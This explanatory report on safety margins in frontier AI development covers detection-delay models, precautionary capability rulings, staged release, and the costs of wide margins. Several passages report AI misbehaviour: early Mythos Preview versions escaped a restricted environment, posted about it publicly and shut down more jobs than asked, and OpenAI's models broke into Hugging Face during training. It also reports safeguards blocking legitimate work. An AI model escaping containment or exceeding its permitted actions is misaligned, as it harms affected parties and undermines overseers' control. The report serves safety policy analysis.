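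OpenAI's framework attaches requirements to levels of ability. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Anthropic (2026), Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first version. Governments have also begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, through laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publication lets outsiders see how much safety margin a developer has left, but they still need evidence that the margin is large enough.

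Developers could also define the margin in terms of risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests starting one level of safeguards at a hundredth of the risk that triggers the next. If the stricter level begins when the yearly risk without safeguards reaches one in 10,000, the earlier one would begin at one in a million. This would keep the margin consistent across different dangers, but estimating a one-in-a-million risk from test scores is probably harder than measuring effective compute.

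### How long a danger can go undetected

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the delay between a model becoming dangerous and testers finding out. They place models on a single scale of danger and give each point on it a test sensitivity *r*, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. If *r* is constant, the chance that testers have noticed a model crossing a danger threshold is

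1 − e^(−*rd*),

where *d* is how far past the threshold the model has gone. As models become more dangerous, more of the tests can detect them, so detection becomes more likely.

In the paper's invented example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per time step.

| Test sensitivity | Average delay when testers notice | Chance that they never notice |
|---|---|---|
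| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The last two rows represent testers who have few tests for the most severe dangers. Their average delay is shorter than with constant sensitivity, but only because it leaves out the crossings they miss. A developer who looked only at past detections could therefore think its testing was improving when it was getting worse.

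Bova and colleagues discuss the frequency of testing mostly in words, but it is easy to add to the model. If testers run constant-sensitivity tests once every *i* units of progress, the average delay is

1/*r* + *i*/2.

The second term is the average wait for the next round of tests. With a sensitivity of 2, testing every unit instead of every two units cuts the delay from 1.5 to 1. But if the faster schedule halves the sensitivity, the delay returns to 1.5. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests that this trade-off happens in practice. If a new model is several units beyond the last one, testing the old model more often doesn't help.

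The model is a simplification that leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, although an AI system could improve at hacking but not at biology. Bova and colleagues also explain that sensitivity is hard to infer from real evaluations, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate a developer's actual delay.

One practical recommendation is to divide the testing budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Developers who test only near the current level could miss a sudden rise in ability, and those who test only for severe dangers would see no trend leading up to them.

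### When nobody can rule a danger out

Arguing about unclear results also causes delay. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold, strengthen the safeguards and check whether the model might have reached the next threshold too.

Anthropic has needed this rule for biology. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a slower, extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

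Anthropic took a similar approach to the threshold for automating the work of its junior researchers. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish without subjective judgement. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

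A rule like this becomes less informative as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting, around the start of 2025, that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Once developers can't rule out a danger for any new model, they have to treat every new model as dangerous, so they need to test whether the safeguards work, for instance by having people act as a model trying to get around them.

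OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much time the rule can gain. After only a few days of unusually strong results, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day, 7 August 2026. It moved tests into isolated environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

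OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, so the rule put the precautions in place more than three weeks earlier than waiting for confirmation would have. But the evidence came from Astra itself, which staff were already using. OpenAI reported no forecast, based on the previous model, that the next one might be Critical.

### Testing before internal use and releasing in stages

Anthropic tried to act earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before making a model widely available to its own staff. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the review was meant to assure the company that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

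Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that one day of testing did not reveal the model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had been most worried about long tasks with network access, which are hard to test in a day. Early versions of the model broke out of a restricted environment and posted about it on public websites. They also shut down more jobs than a user had asked them to. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

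In April, Anthropic took only the first step of a staged release. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, and decided against a general release. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not require this decision. The policy's formal thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to hold the model back. A wider margin on the existing thresholds would therefore not have helped.

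OpenAI released Astra generally but restricted its use for advanced cyber work, and planned to give more defenders access to those capabilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the general version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The restrictions therefore depended partly on safeguards that failed about one time in twelve in that test, with monitoring as a further layer.

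Staged release helps prevent misuse because a developer can learn from a small group of users before millions of people have access. It protects much less against a model that causes harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI kept some large training runs for future versions of Astra on hold beyond the two-week pause, and restarted the largest on 28 August under new security requirements.

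### What wide margins cost

A wide margin causes more false alarms. Astra's safeguards sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. They can cut off access for people trying to fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Anthropic also argues that margins put a company acting alone at a disadvantage. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, it reasons, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful ones lose influence and the ability to do safety research. This is a serious objection to unilateral pauses, but any company that wants to keep going could make the same argument. The objection is weaker against less burdensome precautions. Anthropic reports that it introduced stricter protections against biological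 and chemical misuse in May 2025 at reasonable cost, though it expects higher levels of protection to be much harder to achieve alone.

Precautionary decisions also do little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

### Why the margins may still be too narrow

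Recent cases suggest that developers have had too little warning. OpenAI identified Astra's hacking ability only after it existed. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Even the best results for emergence laws would give less than eight months' notice at ninefold growth, and they come from ordinary benchmarks and much smaller models.

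Biology may offer even less warning. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Part of the evidence was a test in which biology graduates working with the model, and the model working as an agent, were asked to plan a catastrophic scenario. Every plan had critical flaws. That is good evidence about Mythos Preview, but because of this floor effect, the test does not show whether the next model would need to improve a little or a lot to produce a workable plan.

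Developers can choose how large a step to take between tested models, even though they can't control how suddenly an ability will appear. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments could require smaller steps when models approach a danger threshold and past tests have underestimated them. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly let the officer in charge limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was only just below a threshold. Smaller steps take more time and testing, and they would not prevent a surprise from a new training method, but they would keep the next model within the range where the forecast has been checked.
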